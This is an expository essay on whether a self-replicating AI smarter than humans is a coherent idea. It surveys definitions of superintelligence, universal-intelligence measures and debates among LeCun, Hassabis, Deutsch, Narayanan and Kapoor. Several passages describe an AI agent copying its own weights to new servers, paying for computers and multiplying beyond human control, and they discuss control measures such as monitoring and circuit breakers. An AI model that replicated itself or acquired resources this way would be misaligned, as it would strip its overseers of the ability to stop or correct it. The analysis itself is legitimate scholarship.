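# Whether a self-replicating machine smarter than humans is a coherent idea, and how it would differ from ordinary automation

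## What the scenario claims, and what it means to call it coherent

A self-replicating machine smarter than humans would do better than people at most or all kinds of mental work, and it could make more working machines like itself without human help. Nobody has built one. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers warn that someone might, and that humans could lose control of it. Others reply that the idea makes no sense, or that it is a dramatic name for more automation, such as power looms, industrial robots and payroll software.

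In one version of the scenario, a company builds an AI system that can do research, write software, negotiate contracts and learn an unfamiliar job at least as well as the best people can. The system starts copies of itself on other computers. Those copies earn money, rent or buy more computers, and start more copies. In a fuller version, they also direct robots that build factories, which make computers and more robots. The supply of skilled workers then depends on how fast the machines multiply rather than on how many people there are.

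Whether the scenario would be dangerous is a separate question. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the argument from superintelligence (a system far beyond the best humans in practically every field of mental work) to risk also assumes that high intelligence does not bring benevolence. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant have argued that it does, so a person could accept the whole scenario and still expect it to end well. The assumptions behind the superintelligence story are easier to investigate one at a time, and the same work notes that they still lack detailed investigation despite the story's influence.

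### The five premises

1. "Smarter than humans in general" has a definite meaning. The phrase must pick out something that a person could check, at least in principle. The mathematician I. J. Good's definition of 1965, which *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes, asks for a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and that is only as clear as "far surpass" is.

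2. Such ability is possible, and it would have large effects in the world. These can come apart. A machine might out-think every astronomer alive and still have to wait ten years for someone to build the telescope.

3. A machine can reproduce without people. It would have to find the materials and the energy as well as do the assembling.

4. One system can have both properties. A chess program can beat every human player and reproduces nothing, while a computer virus spreads copies of itself and understands nothing. That each property exists somewhere does not put the two in one machine.

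5. The combination differs in kind from earlier automation, so that what people learned from looms and robots would mislead them about it.

A sceptic can reject the machine by refuting any one of the first four claims. The claim about automation is separate, because someone can accept that the machine is possible and still deny that it would be anything new. The two popular dismissals therefore conflict, since anyone who calls the machine "only more automation" has understood its description and can hardly also call that description meaningless.

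The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines automation as the use of technology to perform tasks with reduced or no human involvement. Both a dishwasher and the self-replicating machine fit that definition, so it doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether the machine would be only automation.

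### Butler and Turing

The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life in which human use takes the place of natural selection, and noted that they were changing much faster than animals or plants. He concluded that man was building his own successor and would end up being to the machines what the horse and dog are to man. He wrote that machines would "always" depend on people to breed them, but allowed a few lines later that they might develop reproductive organs, since people would profit from it. He was at least partly joking, as he added that nothing would please mankind more than a fertile union between two steam engines. In *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that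 has destroyed its machines, Butler expanded the letter into a three-chapter treatise by a fictional author. The treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, expresses no fear of any existing machine, only of the speed at which machines are turning into something else. The last chapter also gives a rival's reply, which amounts to saying that such machines would be only more automation. The rival argues that a machine is just an extra limb kept outside the body, so a spade lengthens the forearm and a train is a foot that five hundred people can share.

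The mathematician Alan Turing brought the computer into the story. Turing (1951), in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio lecture, allowed that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and said that even if people kept it in its place by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled. He thought that if this came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. In another radio talk of about the same date, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he went further. Thinking machines would not die, they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, and at some stage one should expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*. Reproduction plays no part in that passage. So Butler's letter has superior machines that people breed, Turing's talk has superior machines that have no need to breed, and neither contains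 the whole scenario. (The theory of machines that build themselves was taking shape in the same years, in the work of the mathematician John von Neumann.)

### Models, weights, inference and agents

Present-day arguments are mostly about AI models. An AI model is a computer program that takes in data, such as a question, and produces a result, such as an answer. Engineers set up a network of simple connected units and train it, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. During training, they feed the network an enormous number of examples, and a procedure adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. These strengths are numbers called weights. After training, the weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware.

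Running a trained model is called inference. When someone asks for a travel plan, the computer combines the request with the weights in a long series of calculations and produces an itinerary. Many computers can run the same weights at once, each as a separate instance. Making a model costs far more than copying it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs about as much as copying any other very large file, though running the copy still takes expensive chips and electricity.

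A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. Companies combine it with other software to make a product, called an AI system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. An AI agent is a system whose extra software, known as scaffolding, lets the model act. The model receives a goal and a description of the situation and outputs a next step, such as a command to open a file. The scaffolding carries out the command and feeds the result back to the model, which outputs another step, and the loop continues until the task is finished or has failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to its definition that an agent makes plans, copes with uncertain outcomes along the way, and works with little or no human oversight. The definition sets no minimum level of intelligence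 for an agent and does not require it to be able to reproduce.

### Copying and self-replication

A system self-replicates when it makes another working instance of itself that can do the same. In copying, people or other machinery make the new instance. Downloading an AI model's finished weights, which are a file, is copying, like printing a book, so it does not mean that AI already reproduces. Some developers post their weights on the internet for anyone to download, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall them after that.

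Suppose an engineer transfers a model's weights to a second server and starts the model there. That is copying. Now suppose that an agent on the first server issues the commands that send its own weights and scaffolding to the second server and start them up, and that the new agent can issue those commands too. That is self-replication. If the agent also finds the money for the second server and keeps both instances running with no human help, the term is autonomous replication. The files on the second server could be the same to the last digit in every case, so inspecting the copy will not tell anyone which of these happened. One has to know what did the work, and whether the product can repeat it. (In none of these cases did the model make a computer chip.)

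Butler's *Erewhon* contains an early objection to drawing the line here. In the middle chapter of the book's treatise, *The Machines*, the author answers critics who say that machines have no reproductive system because people make them. Red clover cannot reproduce without the humble bee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He argues that the bee is part of the clover's system, and that people can be part of the machines' system in the same way.

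This is a fair warning against asking too much. Plenty of living things depend on others to reproduce, and it would be odd to hold machines to a stricter standard. But the comparison doesn't give the scenario what it needs, because people, unlike bees, can see where the process is heading, dislike it, and stop it by closing a factory. They keep that power as long as machines depend on them to reproduce, and most of the worry about machines reproducing without people is about losing it.

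The same chapter's second reply, which holds up better, is that a complicated machine is really a city or a society, in which special machines make each part and others assemble them. It answers the objection that although machinery makes thimbles, no thimble ever made a thimble, and no steam engine was ever made entirely by other steam engines. On that view, an entire industry could reproduce even if no single machine in it can copy itself. Anyone who wants to show that machines cannot reproduce would have to show it for the industry as well as for the engine.

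### Four meanings of "incoherent"

A critic who calls the scenario incoherent may mean that its words have no clear sense. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that intelligence is "a meaningless concept in and of itself". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes this line in a long list of rival definitions of human-level and superhuman AI. If Weizenbaum was right, the scenario needs rewording, but nothing follows about what machines will be able to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing found the same problem with the question "Can machines think?" He observed that if its meaning depended on how people commonly use the words, an opinion poll could answer it, which he considered absurd. He asked instead whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation, which can be tested without defining thinking.

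Or the critic may mean that the idea contradicts itself or known physics, as the idea of a perpetual-motion machine does. Physicists can rule out that machine because they understand what it would be, so this charge depends on the words being clear and does not support the complaint that they are unclear. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing argued that a digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine. If a brain is a machine whose behaviour could in principle be calculated, then a computer with the right program and enough storage and speed would behave like a brain. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy makes such a calculation impossible even in theory. If he was right, a computer could not imitate a brain exactly, but a machine might still reason well without imitating one. Human beings are intelligent and reproduce, so physics cannot forbid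 that combination. This does not settle whether a machine could do both, or whether anything could do both at a level above the human one.

Much everyday scepticism rests on the engineering objection that nobody can build such a machine. Turing thought this was the wisest ground for criticising talk of "electronic brains", and he agreed with it. The computers of 1951 probably had a hundredth or less of the storage they needed, and nobody knew what program to write. He still expected someone to find the program. Bengio and colleagues now list fluent conversation in many languages among the abilities that most experts agree AI systems have. Not knowing how to build a machine today doesn't show that nobody ever will. That would take a further argument, perhaps about physics or cost.

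Finally, the critic may just think the scenario unlikely. Turing gave the example of the pig or the rat one day superseding mankind. He said that hardly anyone would dispute that this could happen in theory, but that nobody worries about it because it would take millions of years. An idea can also be improbable because it requires several claims to be true together, even if nothing is wrong with any of them. Someone who gave each of the first four premises an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the machine a one in sixteen chance. The idea would then be unlikely but still intelligible, and even that chance would be worrying given what might be at stake.

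Defenders can make the same mistake in reverse, by showing that the machine involves no contradiction and then treating this as a forecast. Butler's treatise asks the reader to imagine someone observing the young earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust. If the observer knew no science, they would have thought it impossible for anything conscious to develop there, and they would have been wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who is certain that machines could never develop minds. But it doesn't show how likely they are to do so, since the same argument could equally defend the possibility of walking mountains.

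## Whether "smarter than humans" has a definite meaning

Nearly everyone would say that a competent adult is smarter than a hamster. Comparing intelligence is harder when two minds are good at different things. There is no agreed way to decide whether a great novelist is smarter than a great surgeon, and a machine might differ from people far more than those two differ from each other. The scenario's first premise is that "smarter than humans" means something a person could check. That requires a definition that either settles the hard cases or at least shows which cases are easy.

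### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made its title a standard term. His definition, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), covers any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes a machine that can only win at chess, but probably includes one that beats people at everything except judging poetry competitions.

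"Greatly", "virtually all" and "of interest" are all loose, and so is "humans". I. J. Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual. Bostrom distinguishes a machine as capable as one person from one as capable as all of humanity working together, and reserves "strong superintelligence" for a machine vastly beyond the second. The gap between those two levels is wide, because large companies routinely design and build airliners, which no individual could do. A machine could therefore outdo any living engineer and still be less capable than an aircraft manufacturer.

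Bostrom also distinguishes three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. If it ran a thousand times faster, it would finish a year of thinking in under nine hours. This is the easiest form to understand because it requires no theory of intelligence. It would reach the same answers as a person, and we could measure how much sooner it did.

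A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. Companies and scientific communities are weaker examples of the same thing. Here too, an observer can judge the group's intelligence by its results, and no member has to be a genius. A machine that can copy itself could form such a group from its own copies.

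Bostrom's remaining form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, roughly as people are smarter than other animals. This form is harder to define than the others. One way is to consider whether more time or more workers could make up the difference. A squirrel couldn't follow a proof in geometry even with a thousand years to study it, and neither could a thousand squirrels working together. Similarly, a machine would be smarter in kind if it solved problems that no number of people could solve in any amount of time. But nobody can wait to see what people would do with unlimited time. An observer would see only that the machine had solved a problem people hadn't solved yet, which it might have done just by being faster.

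### A universal score

Bostrom's definition leaves the reader to choose the fields and to judge how much better is "greatly" better. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to remove that judgement with a single number that applies to any agent, human or not. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, and concluded that what they shared was the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

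Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions. It could be a program, a person or a fly.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess or a maze. It takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
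- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest descriptions of 2, 4 and 10 bits (real ones would be far longer). Their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1,024. An agent with expected rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 scores about 0.26. A second agent with expected rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and a perfect 1 scores about 0.16, of which the perfect reward in the most complex environment contributes less than 0.001.

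Legg and Hutter had to weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them, and they gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits those four numbers and continues with 58.

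The formula gives reasonable scores in some clear cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it does superbly in one environment and fails in nearly all the others. It ranks below a very simple learning program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Legg and Hutter add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

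The definition is much less useful for comparing machines with humans. No procedure can calculate K exactly for every environment, so nobody can calculate an exact score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that it is not straightforward to turn the definition into a practical test. Nobody knows how humans would score, either. Legg and Hutter suspect that the human score might not be very high compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. If a fairly simple program might already count as "smarter than humans", the definition doesn't capture what worries people about the scenario.

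A worse problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, just as a recipe can be shorter for a cook who already knows how to make a white sauce. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer on which to measure all the programs. They recognised that changing it could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

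Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the score can depend on the reference machine. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the test, and proved that some choices of machine push its score close to the minimum. For any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, some choice of machine also brings the score close to the maximum. These results use a reference machine on which one strange environment has a very short description, so that it gets most of the weight. That environment behaves normally until the agent departs from a chosen course of action, and then gives it no further reward. Leike and Hutter consider such reference machines unnatural, but they found no accepted rule for picking a natural one, and they concluded that the score is "entirely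 subjective".

Other critics object to the weights even with a sensible reference machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) generalizes the three-environment example by noting that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in those below 100 bits determines nearly the whole score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many settings but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. It is hard to see why success in worlds with short descriptions should count for more than success in the world people live in.

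The formula gives "good at achieving goals in general" a consistent meaning that doesn't refer to humans, but using it to decide which of two real minds is smarter requires a further choice that the mathematics doesn't determine.

### Better at every task that matters

Some comparisons don't depend on how skills are weighted. Suppose a machine scores 90, 80 and 70 in engineering, negotiation and repair work, and a human expert scores 60 in each. The machine is ahead under any set of positive weights because it leads in every skill. This relation is called dominance. It doesn't require the skills to be scored on a common scale, since it depends only on who is ahead in each one.

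Now suppose that the machine scores 95 on two of the tasks and 40 on repair work, while the human still scores 60 on all three. On a plain average, the machine wins by about 77 to 60. But if repair work counts for 70 per cent of the total and the other two tasks for 15 per cent each, the machine's average falls to 56.5 and the human wins. The human wins whenever repair work counts for more than 7/11 of the total, or about 64 per cent. Since neither scores higher on every task, anyone who calls one of them smarter has to defend a set of weights.

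Averaging may also be the wrong way to combine the scores. If a job needs all three abilities in turn, as building a power station does, serious weakness in one can make the project fail, however strong the others are.

The weakness of dominance is that it depends on the list of tasks. Adding a task that the machine does badly turns an easy case into a hard one. Leike and Hutter proved that if the list includes every environment a computer could simulate, no agent dominates another, because for any two that behave differently, some environment favours the first and another favours the second. For example, an environment could reward being unable to read, and on a list that includes it, a literate adult does not dominate a hamster.

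That is why the definition has to refer to every task that *matters*. This qualification does, in a sense, bring in a preference. But someone can openly list the tasks that matter, and other people can then check the scores, which isn't possible with an unexplained claim about overall intelligence.

### Kelly's missing ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence is not a single dimension, "so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept". He compares the idea of a single scale to the old ladder of evolution, which put fish on a low rung and people on a high one. Biologists have given up that ladder, and he thinks AI researchers should give up the single scale. He invites the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, but no existing measurement could produce that ranking. A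 squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which most people could not do.

Kelly is right that intelligence isn't a single ladder, but it doesn't follow that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Parcels have length, width and height, and there's no single correct way to rank a long thin parcel against a short fat one. A parcel that is longer, wider and taller than another is still bigger, so things with several dimensions can sometimes be ranked.

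Kelly also uses the supposedly meaningless idea himself. He expects AI systems to exceed people in many dimensions, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction is about dominance, and it is meaningful because it could turn out true or false. His argument is therefore a case for thinking the machine unlikely, rather than for thinking the idea meaningless.

Kelly's evidence is that two centuries of industry have produced machines that beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine that beats an average person at everything physical. The observation is fair, but two things weaken it as a guide to AI. First, there was little reason to build one machine for tasks as different as digging and braiding hair. Second, a physical tool's shape largely fixes what it can do, whereas the same computer can run both a chess program and a translation program.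 Kelly replies that computers are interchangeable only with unlimited time and memory. That is true, and it means we can't expect an arbitrary computer to do everything quickly, but it doesn't show that the range of things people do is too wide for one system.

### No free lunch

A mathematical result seems to support Kelly's scepticism about minds that are good at everything. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, if every possible problem of a given size counts equally, all search methods do equally well on average, provided that none of them checks the same option twice.

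For example, suppose each of three closed boxes either contains a coin or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens the boxes from left to right, and another from right to left. Each finds a coin on the first try in four of the eight arrangements, on the second try in two, and on the third in one. In the last arrangement there is no coin. A cleverer searcher who uses what was in the earlier boxes to choose the next gets the same counts, because across all eight arrangements the contents of one box give no clue to the contents of another.

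Suppose whoever hides the coins always puts one in the left-hand box, so only four arrangements remain. The left-to-right searcher then succeeds at once every time, and the other succeeds at once half the time. The tie depended on treating all eight arrangements as equally likely.

The real world is like the second case, because its problems nearly always have patterns. If the theorem ruled out machines smarter than people, it would also rule out doctors who diagnose better than a coin toss, since doctors do no better than that on average over all conceivable worlds. Legg and Hutter similarly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their own measure, because they don't weight all environments equally. They accept that someone might prove a more general theorem limiting what computable agents can achieve, but they knew of none.

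A more practical version of the argument does not depend on an average over all worlds. Kelly calls it the engineer's trade-off, and says that a big "do everything" mind cannot do everything as well as specialised ones. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), co-written by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argues similarly that a system with finite energy will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks than if it spreads itself over infinitely many. It recommends, for example, using different AIs to fold proteins and to fold laundry.

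This may well be good advice for engineers, but as an objection to the scenario it compares a general machine with specialised machines, when the relevant comparison is with people. A general machine could be worse than the best protein-folding program at protein folding and worse than the best laundry robot at laundry, yet better than every human at both. It could also use the protein-folding program, as a human biologist does.

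Goldfeder and colleagues note that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, but can do harm when they compete. They also allow that one system could match a specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one. A system with a thousand such parts would be hard to distinguish from a general one by its behaviour alone.

### LeCun and Hassabis

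LeCun had already taken the argument further in December 2025, when he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly over whether general intelligence exists even in humans. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that the concept "makes absolutely no sense", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave chess as an example, saying "we suck" at it because people don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

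Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because it is approximately a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. He also saw chess as evidence of human generality. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, may not play perfect moves, but Hassabis found it astonishing that a species that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

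Goldfeder and colleagues returned to the dispute two months later, arguing that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain is a Turing machine in principle, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In the paper's account, people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

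The sliver is tiny. There are 16 possible rules for turning two yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer, and more than four billion for five facts. LeCun had made a similar count in AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, and the interviewer replied that it was an argument against the word "general". The interviewer's reply seems right. For three hundred facts, nearly every rule is a patternless list with more entries than atoms in the observable universe, and no machine could store it either. If failing at such problems makes humans specialised, it makes everything specialised, and the word no longer distinguishes one mind from another.

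Hassabis's point about Turing machines is too broad, because it also applies to a home computer from the 1980s, which could compute anything computable given unlimited time and memory. People differ from that computer in how much they can learn in an ordinary lifetime, which is a matter of degree. General intelligence in the modest sense, the ability to do well at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, is also a matter of degree, and humans have a lot of it but not all of it.

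The scenario doesn't depend on who was right in this exchange. If people are narrow specialists, they are easier for a machine to surpass, as machines already have at chess. LeCun's own camp also talks about surpassing humans. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which they define as the capability of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", plus useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns a new skill and don't require it to have mastered all human tasks at once, so "any" means any task that someone picks. But if such a machine can be copied, each copy could learn a different task, and Bostrom would call the result a collective superintelligence.

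### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer a more careful case against ranking minds on a single scale. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to sort and weight them. One person could construct a model of intelligence that scores a system at 3.56, and another could construct an equally plausible model that gives a very different score. They also reject IQ as a solution, because language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, and nobody thinks this alone makes them generally as capable as people.

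Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with surprising failures in others, and sometimes both within the same area. Present-day systems fit this description quite well. For example, an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle because of changes too small for people to see. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the program has no real intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to 2019 experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to image features that people do not notice. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

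If this is right, neither sceptics nor enthusiasts should judge a system's overall ability from a single result, whether an absurd mistake or an excellent score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also take up a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider. Anyone who expects AI to become recognisably humanlike before it becomes superhuman may miss what is happening, because a system could surpass people in many important ways without ever resembling them.

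Their argument counts heavily against a single scale but not against dominance, which uses no scale. They think a machine with no important gaps is less likely than one with a mixture of strengths and deficits, which is a forecast about the second set of scores, the one with the 40 in it. The list of "tasks that matter" should be drawn up with human interests in mind, because the scenario is about what would happen to humans. They might object that any such list reflects human interests, but they also recommend judging ability relative to stated goals and environments.

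### How much superiority the scenario needs

No objection so far rules out every sense of "smarter than humans". A universal ranking of minds fails because there are no agreed weights for different abilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also call the comparison incoherent, before making a separate argument about power. Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence still make sense, since people can check them by time taken and work done. His general definition also makes sense if someone specifies which fields and which humans are being compared. It then becomes a strong form of dominance that allows a few exceptions. Quality superintelligence is intelligible, but would be hard to recognise.

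Defenders of the scenario may not need to claim that the machine would surpass humans at virtually everything. Squirrels are better than people at finding acorns, but this doesn't protect them when someone wants to cut down their woods. Similarly, a machine could be hopeless at comforting a child or judging a sonnet and still earn money, obtain computers and start more copies of itself.

For some of the tasks that would sustain it, the machine only has to be good enough. If it can keep a server running and pay the electricity bill, it doesn't matter that a human technician would have done the work more neatly. Being better than people matters when they compete with the machine or try to stop it, for instance in bidding for the same computer chips, winning customers or finding weaknesses in security software. In those contests, its opponents would also look for its blind spots, and an intelligence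 unlike a human's might have some that are easy to exploit once found.

So the machine with scores of 95, 95 and 40 is neither clearly below the human level nor clearly above it. If the 40 is for poetry, the gap makes no difference. If it is for repairing power lines, the answer depends on whether 40 is enough to keep the power on, or whether the machine can pay someone else to do the repairs. The list of necessary tasks is fairly short if the machine stays inside rented computers. If it also needs mines, factories and robots, the list grows to cover much of what the human economy does, and being better than humans at everything that matters becomes nearly the same as being better at everything.

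## Whether ability can go far above the human level, and what it would achieve

A machine could be only slightly better than people at every task that matters, or it could be far better and still achieve little because nobody uses its advice. The physicist David Deutsch argues that no mind can surpass a human one except in speed and memory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people's power has never come from raw intelligence, so a cleverer machine need not be more powerful. If either argument is right, the idea of a machine smarter than humans is still coherent but much less important.

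### Deutsch's universal explainers

The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch replies that people can understand anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the reply at length. Deutsch's argument, which he has also made in an essay and an interview, has four premises.

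1. All thinking is computation.

2. A brain is a universal computer, much as Hassabis argued against LeCun, so it could run any program with enough time and memory.

3. There is only one way to gain understanding, which is to guess at explanations and criticise the guesses. People already do this, and a thinking machine would have to do it too.

4. Technology can make up any difference in speed or memory, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.

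Whatever program makes a machine brilliant could then run on a human brain as well, though perhaps very slowly and with a lot of notepaper. There would be no higher kind of understanding for the machine to reach, and better tools would take care of the slowness. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is his term for a machine that thinks as people do.)

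Critics in the online discussion doubt that running a program amounts to understanding anything. One commenter says that with unlimited time and an infinite notebook they could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows very fast, and still not understand the result. A defender replies that Deutsch never equated computing with explaining. That may be a fair reading, but it weakens the proof, because if explaining is more than computing, the universality of computers doesn't show that people can explain everything. Deutsch adds that a realm only superhumans could understand would be no better than the Greek gods. This seems too harsh, since a theory might involve nothing supernatural and still have too many interacting parts for a person to hold in mind at once.

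In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel raised a more practical problem. More than a fifth of Americans in one literacy survey could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether such people could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, because a difference that common has to lie in "software", meaning the ideas and interests people have picked up. He compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. So a person can have the ability to explain everything, in Deutsch's sense, and never use it. As with Hassabis's argument, we can infer little about what a mind would get done in a given year from what it could do in principle.

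Deutsch calls it a fallacy to worry about machines' better hardware, since the same technology will speed up human thought, as writing did. He expects technology to equalise speed and memory but doesn't say when. A company can move a program to a faster chip in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to move a brain to one, and a person using a very fast computer still has to read its output at human speed.

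### A mind a hundred times faster

Suppose Deutsch is right, and the machine is only what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, with a mind like a good engineer's but a hundred times faster. It would do forty years of work in about five months. Waiting one minute for someone to answer a question would be like a person waiting an hour and forty minutes.

The rest of the world doesn't speed up with it. If thinking makes up a fraction f of a project, and the remainder is waiting for deliveries, experiments or other people, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

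1 / ((1 − f) + f/100)

If a machine did the thinking 100 times as fast as people but laboratory work took as long as before, a project with ten months of thinking and two months of laboratory work would take a little over two months, which is nearly six times as fast. A project that is half waiting would go just under twice as fast. One that is 99 per cent thinking, as may be the case in pure mathematics, would go about fifty times as fast.

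Some problems hardly yield to speed at all. Deutsch's own example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. He concedes that people could not solve many cases of it in the age of the universe. By the crude method of checking every route, a machine that can manage 20 cities could manage 21 if it ran a hundred times faster, but not 22. (Better methods exist, and finding one is a job for an engineer with a lot of time to think.)

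Extra memory would help in a different way. No doctor has read the whole medical literature, so a connection between two rare diseases can go unnoticed if the experts on each have never met. A mind of ordinary intelligence that remembered all of it might notice the connection at once.

Deutsch writes that such machines could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". He would treat them as an open society treats people, giving them full rights and making them answerable to courts that can impose fines. He adds that a machine would give something up by copying itself, because it would have to share its possessions, including the hardware, with the copy. But courts and police have only had to deal with criminals who think about as fast as they do. A gang that could do a century's worth of planning in a year would be a new kind of problem, even if none of its members was unusually clever.

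### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They make the familiar objection that intelligence has no single scale, particularly across species. More originally, they argue that the focus should be on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence.

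Prehistoric people had much the same bodies and brains as people today, but only people today can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to knowledge and tools, and say that large organisations such as governments have also contributed to the progress of civilisation. In that sense, they say, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors.

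The comparison shows that power can grow enormously while intelligence stays the same. It doesn't show that intelligence makes no difference, because a factor that stays the same throughout a comparison can still be necessary for the result. Chimpanzees have had as long as people to invent the steam engine and haven't done so, which suggests that intelligence does matter.

A machine that can write software, sign contracts and hire people could also use the tools and institutions that give humans their power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they want to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Their methods include giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, and fitting circuit breakers that stop it automatically. In their account, people who fear superintelligence give up on limiting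 a system's power and instead try to make sure that the powerful system doesn't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal for controlling very capable machines gives no reason to think that such machines couldn't exist.

Their boldest claim is that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who have the help of AI. They allow for exceptions such as chess, where a person teamed with a machine can hardly do better than play whatever it suggests. Such a team is as strong as the machine only because the person has stopped contributing. The comparison also assumes that people have the machine's help. People trying to stop a machine would need help from other machines, which might not be as good.

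### A low ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that machines will far outperform people, as they do in chess, at relatively few real-world mental tasks, because people in many areas are already close to the limit of what is possible. They describe the remaining mistakes as "irreducible error", which comes from the randomness of events.

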